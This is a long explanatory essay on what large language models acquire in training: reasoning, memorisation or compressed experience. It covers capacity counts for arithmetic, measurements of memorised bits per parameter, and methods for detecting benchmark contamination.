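# Reasoning, Memorisation or Compressed Experience: What Large Learned Models Acquire in Training

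## What training leaves in a model: three accounts

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. Given a question, it produces an answer one fragment at a time, on subjects that now range from cookery to research mathematics. Engineers wrote the procedure that trained the model, but not its answers or the methods for finding them. They ran that procedure on an enormous quantity of text and obtained a network of numbers whose workings they cannot determine just by inspecting it. It is therefore an open question what the model acquires in training. It may have stored answers, or near copies of them. It may hold a condensed summary of the text and draw plausible answers from that. Or it may have acquired general methods, which it applies anew to each problem.

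Veteran researchers disagree about this, sometimes rudely. In *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, a July 2026 essay in Quanta Magazine, an OpenAI researcher puts air quotes around "scientific" when describing his critics' papers, and one of those critics calls claiming abilities in advance investment rather than science. The disagreement matters to anyone who has to rely on a model, because a general method should carry over to questions that a store of answers doesn't cover.

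### How training works

Text enters the model as tokens, each a word or part of a word. A long number is usually split into several tokens of a few digits each. The model is a neural network, a long chain of simple arithmetic operations with billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. Given any sequence of tokens, the network outputs a probability for every token that might come next. Kambhampati (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Reason and Plan?*, describes the task as predicting the distribution of the nth token from the n−1 before it, and therefore calls GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT, roughly a 3,001-gram model of language. To write an answer, the program picks a token from the distribution, appends it to the text and runs the network again.

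The weights start out as random numbers, so the first outputs are noise. In pretraining, the first and largest stage, the program takes a passage, has the network predict each token from the ones before it, and computes the loss. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the network gave to the token that came next. With logarithms to base two, a probability of one half gives a loss of one bit, and a probability of 1/1,024 gives a loss of ten bits. The program then uses calculus to find which way to move each weight to lower the loss, and moves them all slightly that way. It repeats this over trillions of tokens. Once training ends, the weights stay fixed, so anything the model uses to answer a later question, beyond the text of the question, is stored in them.

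The training loss depends only on the probabilities a network gives to the text, so it leaves open how the network produces them. Suppose the training text contains the line 4,736,205,918 + 2,895,471,366 = 7,631,677,284. The network lowers its loss by giving high probabilities to the digits after the equals sign. The same probabilities lower the loss equally whether the network has stored the line, adjusts an estimate from similar lines, or has learned to carry out column addition.

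A pretrained model continues text and is a poor assistant, so developers tune it on sample instructions with good responses and on people's preferences between answers. A more important addition came from a 2022 finding, described in Quanta Magazine, that models did better on simple logic and mathematics problems when the prompt included worked examples or just told them to think step by step. Researchers call the text a model writes before its final answer a chain of thought. Since OpenAI's o1 in 2024, developers have trained models to write such text without being told to, and they sell the results as reasoning models.

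Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, describe this training using R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, as their example. The developers assemble many problems whose answers a program can check. For each problem, the model writes several attempts, each a chain of thought followed by an answer. The checker marks the answers, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to make sequences ending in correct answers more likely and the others less likely. This is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. Since the checker marks only the answer, a muddled chain of thought that ends in a correct answer earns the same reward as a sound one. Kambhampati and colleagues think of the process as compiling the checker's signal into the weights. Like pretraining, it selects for correct outputs but leaves open how the network produces them.

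### Memorisation and approximate retrieval

Bender, Gebru and colleagues gave the deflationary view its best-known name in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021). They argue that a language pairs forms with meanings, but the training data contain only the forms. On their account, a language model is therefore a device for "haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms", guided by how those forms tend to combine. They were writing about models of the BERT and GPT-3 generation, and they cited experiments in which researchers removed accidental cues from tests of language understanding and found that the models had been relying on them.

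The argument is weaker for arithmetic than for conversation, because column addition is a procedure on forms. A child can carry it out digit by digit without thinking about quantities, and a system with access only to form could in principle learn it. So even if Bender, Gebru and colleagues are right about meaning, showing that a model has no general procedure requires the further claim that it only recombines sequences from its training data.

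Subbarao Kambhampati, a planning researcher at Arizona State University, makes that claim more precisely. A database returns a record exactly as it was entered, whereas a language model, in his description, reconstructs a completion token by token from patterns that resemble the prompt. He calls this approximate retrieval. Because the reconstruction is loose, the model is not guaranteed to reproduce even an answer that was in its training data, and it can produce both new-seeming text and invented facts. Ordinary memorisation, in which a model gets an item right because that item or a near copy was in the training data, is the limiting case of approximate retrieval.

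In *Beyond the Black Box*, a survey of theory about language models, Gan, Ren and colleagues (2026) report work on "mosaic memory", in which models piece a passage together from partly overlapping or similar sequences in the training data. A model may therefore be answering a test question from memory even if a word-for-word search of the training data doesn't find that question.

Kambhampati's position has shifted a little with the evidence. In 2024 he wrote that nothing he had read or done gave him a compelling reason to believe that models reason or plan. By 2026 he had told Quanta Magazine that "we are in wondrous times" and placed the models "somewhere in the middle" between pattern matching and reasoning, though closer to pattern matching. On this hypothesis, the chain of thought works like muttering to oneself to jog one's memory, because it fills the model's context with text that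 makes a good completion more likely. He thinks that most of the time the models have probably not learned the algorithm for a task and instead draw on an ever larger stock of examples and reward signals, but he does not consider the case closed. The weakness of this hypothesis is that a sufficiently fine blend of patterns could imitate almost any procedure, so it only has content if it implies failures that researchers can look for.

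### Compressed experience

In *ChatGPT Is a Blurry JPEG of the Web*, the science-fiction writer Ted Chiang (2023) proposes that a language model is a lossy compressed copy of the text on the Web, meaning that the compression discarded detail that nobody can recover. He opens with an example from 2013, when workers at a German construction company noticed that their Xerox photocopier was changing the numbers on a floor plan. Three rooms of 14.13, 21.11 and 17.42 square metres all came out labelled 14.13, because the machine had saved space by storing one copy of patches it classed as similar and reusing it. On this account, the facts a model invents are like the wrong room sizes, errors of reconstruction that look as clear as correct information.

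Chiang also recognised that compression can involve more than blurring. The best way to compress a file of a million arithmetic problems is probably to work out the principles of arithmetic and write a calculator, which could reproduce the file and also solve problems outside it. GPT-3 was nearly always right on sums with two-digit numbers, but only about one time in ten with five-digit numbers. Memorisation alone could not explain its correct answers, because sums like 245 + 821 are rare on the Web, but its errors suggested that it failed to carry the one. Chiang concluded that it had only a superficial approximation of arithmetic. GPT-3 dates from 2020, and new tests would be needed to show whether the finding applies to current models.

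Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, starts from the same idea and reaches the opposite conclusion. The Decoder's *OpenAI co-founder explains the secret sauce behind unsupervised learning* summarises his 2023 talk at the Simons Institute in Berkeley, and a LessWrong post, *On Ilya Sutskever's "A Theory of Unsupervised Learning"*, includes a rough machine transcript. Sutskever argues that every predictor can serve as a compressor, and every compressor as a predictor. If two files are joined and compressed together, a good compressor will use patterns in the first to shorten the second. The space this saves, compared with compressing them separately, measures the structure they share. If the first file were the Web, with its many explanations of carrying in arithmetic, and the second a list of sums, a good enough compressor would use the explanations, which Chiang found GPT-3 failed to do.

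Sutskever adds that training amounts to a search through small programs, because a neural network is a kind of circuit, circuits can compute, and training adjusts the network's weights. On this view, bigger networks should come closer to the ideal compressor, which would find the shortest program that outputs the data. He offered this argument loosely, conceded that the behaviour of GPT models can be explained without compression, and turned to images for independent support. In 2020 OpenAI had trained a network to predict the next pixel of a picture. As its predictions improved, a simple classifier using the network's internal activity got better at identifying what the picture showed. This is decent evidence that prediction builds features useful for other tasks, but it falls well short of showing that training finds the shortest program, or anything near it.

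Chiang and Sutskever, then, describe the same progression but differ over how far training takes a model along it. Chiang said his analogy would no longer hold if models produced output good enough to train new models. Developers now routinely train on model-written solutions, but they first run them through a checker, which supplies some of the quality that the raw output lacks. Sutskever has become more guarded. In *Ilya Sutskever*, a late 2025 interview with Patel, he says that models "generalize dramatically worse than people". He compares them to a student who has practised competitive programming for 10,000 hours and memorised every technique, and says that a student who did well after 100 hours will probably have the better career.

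### Reasoning

Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI holds the third view with little qualification. "The whole point is that the model is reasoning like a human would," he told Quanta Magazine. The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers explain why math is the road to AGI* reports his argument from a 2026 podcast. He argues that a single mistake invalidates a proof, however long, and loose blending would be expected to introduce one somewhere. A system that produces correct long proofs must therefore be able to keep an argument consistent and to find and repair its own errors.

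The main example is a geometry problem. In 1946 Paul Erdős asked how many pairs of points, among n points in the plane, can be exactly 1 unit apart. He conjectured that the maximum grows only barely faster than n, as n^(1+o(1)), where the o(1) term shrinks to zero as n increases. OpenAI (2026) announced on 20 May that one of its models had disproved this. The proof constructs arrangements with at least n^(1+δ) such pairs for infinitely many n, where δ is fixed and above zero. The Princeton mathematician Will Sawin has since shown that δ can be 0.014. Outside mathematicians checked the proof. OpenAI says the model was a general-purpose one that had not been trained specifically for mathematics or fitted with a system for searching through proofs.

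The model does not seem to have recalled a finished solution, since most experts believed the opposite of what it proved. Approximate retrieval is harder to rule out. The tools came from algebraic number theory, where specialists knew them well, and the surprise was their use on a question about points in the plane. OpenAI had also run the model on a collection of Erdős problems, and a success picked out of many attempts is weaker evidence of reliability than success on a single try. On the podcast, Bubeck himself left open whether scientific progress is ever more than clever recombination with some reasoning added. Still, a recombination that holds together across a research-level proof is far from haphazard stitching, and anyone who calls it retrieval still has to explain how the pieces came to fit.

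Reading the model's chain of thought, as Bubeck invites us to do, does little to settle the matter. OpenAI released a rewritten summary, and experiments on other models have cast doubt on whether such text reflects the computation that produces the answer. The name also makes readers more inclined to trust the text. McDermott (1976), in *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity*, mocked programmers who called a program's main loop UNDERSTAND and then credited the program with understanding. He called such labels wishful mnemonics and advised programmers to call the loop G0034 instead, then see whether they could convince anybody that G0034 implements some part of understanding. "Reasoning model" and "chain of thought" are such labels, which is why Kambhampati and colleagues write "intermediate tokens" instead. The warning applies equally to "parrot" and "retrieval", which also assume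 a conclusion about the mechanism.

A testable definition of reasoning has to leave out resemblance to human thought. Song, Han and Goodman (2026), in *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures*, call that resemblance controversial and describe formal reasoning as explicit, rule-based manipulation of symbols. A workable definition of reasoning is reaching an answer by applying a general procedure to the content of the problem, through intermediate results. This definition doesn't require consciousness, and even a pocket calculator nearly meets it.

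### One sum, three predictions

Under these definitions, the accounts overlap. Compression means describing data in fewer bits by exploiting its regularities, so more regular data can be compressed further. The shortest description of a very large number of sums is the rule for adding, so a model that compressed them perfectly would hold that rule, and applying it is reasoning in the sense just given. Apart from its area code, a telephone number can't be compressed this way, because nothing about the subscriber or the neighbours' numbers helps to predict it. A model that gets the number right must have stored it, and can do so in the same weights that hold the rule for adding.

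The second account is distinct from the other two because a model can learn partial regularities, which fall between the full rule and the raw record. In addition, for example, the last digit of a sum depends only on the last digits of the two numbers, and the first digit or two usually follow from a rough estimate of size. A model that had learned only these two regularities would get the first and last digits right and guess the middle ones, which depend on the carries. Adding two ten-digit numbers is therefore a good way to tell the accounts apart. The table presents each account in its pure form, using Chiang's version of compression, which is lossy and incomplete.

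| Test | Approximate retrieval | Lossy compression | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sums absent from the training data | Mostly wrong, unless a near copy exists | Close, with errors in the middle digits | Right, with occasional slips |
| Letters for digits, with a key | Collapse | Some loss, since many regularities belong to the familiar digits | Little change |
| Thirty-digit numbers | Collapse | Accuracy drops quickly beyond familiar lengths | Right, given room for the steps; slips add up |
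| Inside the network | Traces of particular sums | Several rough estimates that combine | Parts that add columns and pass on a carry |

In the second test, letters replace digits, with A for 0, B for 1 and so on, so 4,736,205,918 becomes EHDGCAFJBI. A person who can add will find sums in this notation tedious but no harder in principle.

A real model need not fit a single column. As compression improves, the third column's predictions become more like the fourth's, and at the limit no test of answers could separate them. A person adding on paper also combines memory and procedure, recalling that 8 and 6 make 14 and following a procedure to carry the 1. Kambhampati makes the same division for planning, where a solver must know the available actions and assemble them into a plan whose steps do not undo one another. He grants that models are often good at the first part, but argues that many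 published claims that models can plan rest on mistaking it for the second.

### Why a correct answer does not decide

For the same reason, a conclusion about one capability does not carry over to another in the same model. Answers in code and mathematics can be checked automatically, so developers can use a lot of reinforcement learning there. Answers to questions about a friend's grief or a minor point of local law can't be checked this way, so they depend more on what the pretraining text contained. Sutskever told Patel he suspects that developers choose training problems partly to help new models do well on public tests, which would raise scores more than general ability.

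A correct answer alone is compatible with any of the three accounts. Kambhampati's example is the interview question about why manhole covers are round. The first candidate to hear it may have had to think, while a candidate who answers it well today has most likely read a book of interview questions. The two can give identical answers. Similarly, Bubeck announced that OpenAI's models had found solutions to ten Erdős problems then marked as open. Many readers took this to mean ten new proofs, but the models had mostly found existing solutions in the literature. According to Bubeck, OpenAI's systems have since produced more than ten original solutions.

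Song and colleagues note that researchers mostly judge reasoning by a model's outputs, because the networks remain largely opaque. They add that some performance that looks adequate becomes unreliable when the question changes slightly. Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute worries that a model may be right for the wrong reasons. She does not dispute that reasoning models work better than their predecessors. She also grants that the mechanism may matter little for some purposes, as when scientists use AlphaFold, Google's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, without knowing which statistical associations it relies on. Bubeck goes further and told Quanta Magazine that discussing what the models can do is more productive than objecting to how they do it.

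He has a point wherever someone can check each answer. Anyone with a calculator can verify a ten-digit sum, and a proof that survives expert scrutiny is valid whatever produced it. Mitchell's concern matters when nobody can check, or when the user wants to know how the model will do on the next question, which may be longer or stranger than the last. Outsiders can run only some of the tests that could show this. Anybody can give a commercial model altered sums, but inspecting its weights or training data requires access that the leading companies do not give. Researchers can study smaller, open models instead, but every researcher interviewed for the essay conceded that failures found in those models may not carry over to the newest ones.

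## Counting whether the answers could have been stored

The simplest test needs no access to a model's weights or training data. It compares the number of bits the model can hold with the size, in bits, of a lookup table that lists every question in the task with its answer and computes nothing. If the table is much larger than the model's capacity, a model that reliably answers questions drawn at random from the whole task must be doing something other than looking up the answers. Philosophers and computer scientists came up with this comparison while arguing about minds, decades before anyone could apply it to a large language model.

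### Machines that answer from a list

The philosopher Ned Block, in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), argued that whether behaviour is intelligent depends on the internal processing that produces it. He imagined a machine that stores a list of every sensible conversation up to some length. When a judge types a line, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins with the exchange so far and prints the next line from it. Its replies are as sensible as those of the people who wrote the list, but Block denied that the machine is intelligent. A later reply, *Behaviorism and psychologism*, argues that the machine's defect lies in its linguistic behaviour rather than its processing. Block's argument only needs the list to be possible in principle.

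The computer scientist Hector Levesque, in *Is it Enough to Get the Behaviour Right?* (2009), thought that "in principle" was hiding the problem. His target was John Searle's Chinese Room, in which a man who knows no Chinese follows a rule book and hands out convincing replies in Chinese. Nobody knows what such a book would contain, so Levesque moved the argument to addition. A person who cannot add sits in a room and receives lists of twenty ten-digit numbers. Book A has ten billion chapters, each with ten billion sections, and so on to a depth of twenty. The person turns to the chapter given by the first number, the section given by the second, and eventually finds the sum printed there. Levesque takes it as uncontroversial that this person is not adding. But Book A would have 10^200 entries, and he puts the number of atoms in the universe at about 10^100. (The usual estimate is nearer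 10^80, which makes matters worse for the book.)

Book B is a pamphlet that gives the same answers as Book A but, unlike Book A, could exist. It contains a ten-by-ten table of single-digit sums and four short procedures. The first looks up two digits in the table. The second uses the first to add a digit to a running total, the third repeats this down a column of twenty digits, and the fourth writes down the last digit of the column's total, carries the rest and moves one column to the left. According to Levesque, someone who memorises Book B has learned to add, even without realising that the marks stand for numbers.

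Aaronson (2011), in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, generalised the point. People decide that they are talking to another mind after a finite exchange, which he generously puts at up to 10^20 bits. A table could therefore list every possible history of the conversation, along with what a given person would say next. The table would not fit in the observable universe, but it would be finite, and a computer can in principle consult any finite table. Anyone who claims that no computer could pass a conversation test therefore has to argue from limits on resources such as memory and time. Aaronson also reports a reply that critics make to Searle, that a program compact enough to exist would need representations of concepts and capacities for learning and reasoning, if only to explain how something so small could behave so well. He finds the reply interesting but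 declines to endorse it as a criterion for having a mind. Judging a model's arithmetic requires only the weaker claim that a small program that correctly answers a huge range of questions can't be a complete list of the answers.

### The count for addition

There are 10^10 strings of ten digits, including those with leading zeros, so there are 10^20 ordered pairs to add. Each sum can be any number up to nearly 20 billion and takes about 34 bits to record, so the full table needs 3.4 × 10^21 bits. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) estimate in *How much do language models memorize?* that a model can store about 3.6 bits per parameter. At that rate, a model with a trillion parameters would hold 3.6 × 10^12 bits, and the table is about 940 million times too large. Since a + b equals b + a, about half the entries are redundant, but removing them would still leave the table about 470 million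 times too large.

| Digits in each number | Pairs | Bits per sum | Full table, in bits | Compared with 3.6 × 10^12 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10^4 | 7.4 | 7.4 × 10^4 | a negligible share |
| 3 | 10^6 | 10.7 | 1.1 × 10^7 | 0.0003% |
| 5 | 10^10 | 17.3 | 1.7 × 10^11 | 5% |
| 6 | 10^12 | 20.7 | 2.1 × 10^13 | 6 times too large |
| 10 | 10^20 | 33.9 | 3.4 × 10^21 | 940 million times too large |

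A model that used all its capacity to store part of the table would hold about 10^11 ten-digit sums, or one pair in a billion, so it would fail on almost every sum drawn at random. Levesque makes the same argument about a book that lists only 10^20 of his 10^200 answers.

The amount of training text also limits how many answers a model could have stored. Morris and colleagues mention a recent model trained on 15 trillion tokens. A line adding two ten-digit numbers takes at least ten tokens, so a corpus of that size containing only such lines would cover fewer than one in 60 million of the possible pairs.

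We learn little from the count when the numbers are short, because a table of three-digit sums would fit easily in almost any language model. GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, had room for the whole five-digit table more than three times over, but it still got most five-digit sums wrong. Having room for a table is not evidence that a model contains one, so the test can only rule a table out.

The counting argument also applies only to what the model does with its own weights. Levesque would not let the person in the room call someone for help or use a calculator. Similarly, if a commercial product passes sums to a calculator program, its answers don't show what the model learned.

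### Measuring what a network can hold

The figure of 3.6 bits comes from experiments in which researchers train networks on material with no pattern to learn. In the best-known early experiment of this kind, from 2017, Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues took a standard collection of 50,000 photographs in ten classes and replaced the labels with random ones, so that a picture of a frog might be labelled a truck. Ordinary image networks learned to reproduce the random labels perfectly, even when the researchers replaced the pictures with noise.

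This result overturned a common explanation of why networks do well on new images. The explanation was that a network's design, or the penalties engineers add during training to keep the weights small, left it too little freedom to memorise its examples, so it had to learn something general. Zhang and colleagues showed that the same networks had more than enough freedom to memorise them. This is unsurprising in hindsight, because 50,000 random choices among ten classes amount to about 166,000 bits, and one of the networks had about 1.6 million parameters. Yet when trained on the true labels, that network classified most new photographs correctly. It evidently did more than memorise, even though it had the capacity to memorise everything, so spare capacity proves little about what any particular model has learned.

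Zhang and colleagues showed that networks can memorise. Morris and colleagues set out to measure how much, and began by replacing the usual definition, under which a model has memorised a passage if some prompt makes the model produce it. That definition is too broad, because a suitable prompt can make a model produce almost any string, and a model that can add will produce a sum it has never seen.

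Their definition uses information theory. The entropy H(X) of a data source X is the average number of bits needed to describe what it produces, and H(X | M) is the number still needed by someone who already has M. If M is the trained model, it holds H(X) − H(X | M) bits about its training data. Some of those bits describe the process that generated the data, which Morris and colleagues write as Θ. They count these as generalisation. The rest are specific to the examples that happened to be in the training set, and the paper calls them unintended memorisation:

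unintended memorisation = H(X | Θ) − H(X | Θ, M)

But entropy is a property of random sources, and a researcher has one model and one training set. Morris and colleagues therefore restate the definition using Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs a given string. No program can compute that length in general, so they approximate it with the string's length when compressed using the model's predictions, which equals the model's total loss on the string. A second model, the reference, stands in for Θ. The trained model has memorised a passage to the extent that using it makes the compressed passage shorter than it would be with the reference alone.

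Morris and colleagues give the example of a training line that states the value of 2^100, a number with 31 digits. Storing those digits directly would take about 103 bits. A reference model that can work out powers needs almost none, so a trained model that gets the line right isn't counted as having memorised it. Similarly, a reference that can add doesn't need the 34 bits it would take to store a ten-digit sum, but it would still need them for an unlisted telephone number. The method's weakness is that it depends on what the reference can do. If the reference couldn't add, a trained model that had learned addition would seem to have memorised its sums. For real text, the reference was either a model of the same size trained on all the data or a larger one that predicted the text better, and neither is the true source of the text.

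Random strings avoid this difficulty, since there is nothing to generalise. The researchers drew sequences of 64 tokens from a vocabulary of 2,048, so each sequence carried 704 bits. They trained models built like the early language model GPT-2, with 100,000 to 20 million parameters, for a million steps on sets of different sizes. Models with enough capacity memorised the small sets completely. As the sets grew, the total stored rose and then levelled off at 3.5 to 3.6 bits per parameter. Storing each weight in 32 bits instead of 16 raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83, so most of the extra bits did not add to what the models could memorise.

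When Morris and colleagues trained models on real text, loss on unseen text got worse as the training set approached the model's capacity, then improved quickly once the set contained more bits than the model could hold. They connect this with grokking, a late shift in training from memorising the examples to solving unseen ones. One theory they mention is that a full model has to share information between examples, which leads it to general patterns. The timing fits this theory, but the experiment doesn't show what happens inside the network.

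They also gave the models the first half of training passages and checked whether the models could complete them. On the largest training sets, the success rate was nearly the same as for passages outside the training set, so the completions came from general predictability. However, the researchers had carefully removed duplicates, so this result doesn't extend to a famous speech that appears on thousands of web pages. A model with 8 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens of training text has capacity for about 0.002 bits per token, so it can't have memorised most of the text, but it could still hold a few million popular passages word for word.

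### Why the measurements disagree

Other teams have found different numbers. Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li trained models on invented biographies and found that they stored about 2 bits per parameter when training showed each fact 1,000 times, but only 1 bit with 100 showings, because facts shown too few times fill less of the available space. Tan, Du and Feng (2026), in *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?*, saw the same effect with random strings. Their model of 2.2 million parameters held 3.04 bits per parameter after 16,000 training steps and 3.95 after 256,000. The second number is close to the one Morris and colleagues found at 32-bit precision. Tan, Du and Feng also froze the model and trained only a small set of added weights, called an adapter. Adapters held between 2 and 3.4 bits per parameter, depending partly on where in the network they were placed.

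In *How Much Information Can We Fit Inside a Transformer?*, Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026) counted a set of facts as memorised only if the model got every one right. This standard is stricter than that of Morris and colleagues, who added up partial savings on each sequence. The facts were random triples in the style of "Paris, capital of, France". Basareh's team tuned the training settings far more thoroughly than earlier teams and showed each fact up to 40,000 times. For the larger sets, they found between 2.04 and 2.19 bits per parameter.

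The abstract of that paper makes the more dramatic claim that capacity grows exponentially with the width of the network, the number of values it uses to represent each token. This depends on which parameters one counts. The largest set had 49,920 facts, each naming one of 16,640 entities, which comes to about 700,000 bits. The smallest network that memorised it had a table with a row of 19 numbers for every entity and relation, which made up 99% of its parameters. Counting only the other 4,617 parameters would give about 150 bits each, but including the table lowers the figure to about 2.2 bits per parameter, as Basareh and colleagues themselves report. Allen-Zhu and Li, like Morris and colleagues, kept a fixed vocabulary, so their networks had no table that grew with the facts, which is another reason not to expect identical results.

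None of this matters for ten-digit addition. Developers commonly store each weight in 16 bits, so a file of a trillion weights contains 1.6 × 10^13 bits, however training uses them. The addition table is 200 million times larger. This conclusion doesn't depend on the 3.6-bit figure, which comes from networks of at most 20 million parameters and may not hold for one 50,000 times larger. The figure matters only for tables close to the limit of what the file could hold. The six-digit table, with its duplicate half removed, takes about 10^13 bits, which would fit in the file but is nearly three times the capacity the figure implies.

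Companies often keep the size of their models secret, so the other half of the calculation is uncertain. In *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, Li (2026) estimates size by reversing the capacity argument. If facts take up space, a model that recalls a greater number of obscure facts must be larger. Li asked 93 open models, with between 135 million and 1.6 trillion parameters, for facts such as the founding years of little-known institutions. Their scores rose steadily with the logarithm of their size. These estimates can be wrong by a factor of three in either direction, which is too coarse for most purposes but makes no practical difference when the gap is in the hundreds of millions.

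A model has to store the founding year of an obscure museum, just as it would a telephone number. The year takes about nine bits if the plausible range is five centuries. Li found that newer open models did no better on such facts than older ones of the same size, while other researchers have reported rapid gains per parameter on general benchmarks, where a better method can do more in less space. A method for adding saves far more space, since a table of sums grows a hundredfold when both numbers gain a digit, while the procedure hardly grows.

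### What the count leaves open

Ruling out the full table leaves every possibility between the table and Book B, including many mixtures of recall and procedure. Šekrst and Skansi (2021) point out in *Is Complexity Important for Philosophy of Mind?* that a child who had memorised longer multiplication tables would have less left to work out. Someone with a list of all the sums of two ten-digit numbers could even use it to add much longer numbers in ten-digit blocks, which would be column addition with ten billion different digits instead of the usual ten.

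A rule that is small and mostly right is more troubling. Suppose a model works out each digit of a sum from the two digits in that column and the two in the column to its right. It adds the digits in the first column, then adds 1 if those in the column to the right total 10 or more on their own, ignoring any carry from further right. A table for this rule has 10,000 entries of one digit each, about 33,000 bits, which fewer than 10,000 parameters could hold. The rule gives the exact answer for roughly 65% of ten-digit sums. Including one more column to the right raises that to around 96% and takes about a million parameters.

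Such a model would pass the count easily, and on random questions it would look like a good adder with occasional slips. Its errors are systematic, though. Given 3,333,333,337 + 6,666,666,665, the two-column rule produces 9,999,999,902 instead of 10,000,000,002, because the carry has to travel the whole length of the number. Approximate retrieval also passes the count, because a model can combine short stored fragments in an enormous number of ways.

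Basareh and colleagues give an example of how training can move a network along this range. Some of their datasets had a regularity, such as a symmetric relation, in which "A is a sibling of B" always came with "B is a sibling of A". Thoroughly tuned networks needed fewer parameters to memorise these datasets than to memorise unpatterned ones, so they must have used the pattern to save space. When the researchers tuned only the learning rate and batch size, the networks needed as many parameters as if the facts were unrelated. The same design can therefore store a regularity once or all of its instances, depending on details of training that can't be seen in a parameter count.

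Tan and colleagues could say more about three-digit addition because they controlled the training examples. They started with a small open model that already got 77% of these sums right and trained an adapter on 2,000 of them, which raised the model's accuracy on unseen sums to about 95%. Storing the 2,000 answers would take about 21,000 bits. After a correction for chance differences between the two sets, the adapter compressed these answers by only about 193 bits more than comparable unseen ones. So very little of the improvement came from remembering particular sums, although the model could have held the full table for three-digit addition many times over. The result doesn't explain how the model got 77% right before this training.

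Finally, counting can rule out stored answers for a task with many possible questions, but not for a short, fixed list. Ten-digit addition has 10^20 possible questions, while a public benchmark may have a thousand. If each offers four choices, the answer key takes 2,000 bits, which fewer than 600 parameters could hold. Even a very small language model could have memorised that, so a high score on a published test is a reason to check the training data.

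## Searching the training data for the answers

For a short public test, where counting can't help, a researcher can search the training data for the questions or check whether training on them changed the model's answers. The presence of test questions or answers in the training data is usually called contamination. Checks for it range from a quick text search to experiments that train hundreds of models.

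### Matching the text

The simplest search breaks each test question into n-grams, runs of n consecutive words, and looks for the same runs in the training text. In *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?*, Reddy and Karmakar (2026) applied a version of this to MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects from law to physics. They searched the web for 513 of its questions, nine per subject. They flagged a question if the results contained more than 30% of its eight-word runs and the full text of the right answer, and 13.8% of the questions met both conditions. Philosophy had the highest rate, 66.7%, but that is only six of nine questions.

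Reddy and Karmakar searched the web rather than any model's training data, so they could show only that the questions were online and could have been collected for training. They also estimate that contamination raised scores by about four percentage points, but they calculated this by multiplying the reported accuracy by the contamination rate and then by 0.4, rather than by comparing a model's scores on flagged and unflagged questions.

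A search for exact runs of words also misses anything phrased differently. A training page that asks for the sum of 2,895,471,366 and 4,736,205,918 may have no eight-word run in common with a test question that puts the larger number first and uses a plus sign. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (2026) examined the training data of Olmo 3, an open model whose developers publish its training data. The developers had tried hard to filter out duplicates of test questions, but reworded versions were still widespread.

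The same researchers then trained models further on reworded questions. Accuracy on MuSR, a test of reasoning about short stories such as murder mysteries, rose by up to 22 percentage points, while accuracy on a control test stayed flat. Training on a realistic number of reworded questions also raised accuracy on other questions from the same test, which the models had not seen in any form. The models had learned something about that test's kind of question that didn't carry over to a different test, which the researchers call shallow generalisation. The gain from training on one programming test, however, did carry over to a second. If contamination commonly helps models with unseen questions from the same test, deleting the contaminated questions won't fully correct the score.

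### Finishing the question

A second check needs no access to the training data. The researcher types in the first part of a test question and sees whether the model produces the rest, which skill at mathematics alone would not enable it to do. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, did this with Qwen2.5, a family of open models from the Chinese company Alibaba, and with Llama 3.1, a model of similar size from Meta. One question from MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, begins "For how many positive integers n > 1 is". Given only those words, Qwen2.5 produced the rest of the original question, "2^24 a perfect nth power?", and then the right answer, 7. Llama produced a different question, about divisors.

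The table gives the percentage of questions that each model completed word for word.

| Test | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, from the first 60% | Llama 3.1, from the first 60% | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, from the first 80% | Llama 3.1, from the first 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 54.6 | 3.8 | 65.8 | 17.8 |
| AIME 2024 | 20.0 | 0 | 56.7 | 13.3 |
| AIME 2025 | 0 | 0 | 16.7 | 10.0 |
| Minerva Math | 0.4 | 0 | 2.9 | 2.2 |
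| LiveMathBench, May 2025 | 0 | 0 | 5.0 | 5.0 |

Both models came out before the 2025 exam for AIME, an annual American competition, but they could still complete some of its questions from the first 80%, presumably because such questions tend to end in stock phrases. The baseline for any test is therefore how often a model completes questions it can't have seen. Qwen2.5's result on MATH-500 far exceeds that baseline. The Minerva Math questions had been public since 2022, yet neither model could complete many of them, so a model hasn't necessarily stored a test just because it has long been public.

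Qwen2.5-Math-7B also answered 53.6% of the MATH-500 questions correctly when given only the first 60% of each question, against 2.4% for Llama. Wu and colleagues note that its responses contained coherent worked solutions, and they suspect that it had seen published solutions. But a model that recalled the rest of a question could then solve it in the ordinary way, so this check mostly detects whether a model remembers the questions, not whether it remembers their answers.

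For a clean comparison, Wu and colleagues wrote a program that randomly combines whole numbers from 0 to 100, and fractions, squares and cubes made from them, into arithmetic expressions of one to 20 steps. They used it to generate 1,000 problems for each number of steps, all after Qwen2.5's release. With the models' usual prompt format, accuracy fell gradually as the number of steps grew, leaving plenty of room for improvement. The generated problems also bear on a dispute about reinforcement learning. Training with random rewards had raised Qwen2.5's score on MATH-500 but brought no reliable gain on these problems.

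Long random sums differ from competition problems, so subtracting one score from the other wouldn't show how much of the MATH-500 result came from memory. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that Qwen2.5 does well on LiveMathBench and AIME 2025, which it could not have memorised. The model could therefore do some mathematics, even though its MATH-500 score was inflated.

### Extracting training text

Researchers who study privacy and copyright use a stricter version of the completion test, starting from text they know was in the training data. *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (2022) defines a string s as extractable with k tokens of context if the training data contain some passage p of k tokens followed by s, and the model produces s when given p and always choosing the most likely next token. For example, if the training data contain "My phone number is 555-6789" and the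 model completes "My phone number is" with "555-6789", the number is extractable.

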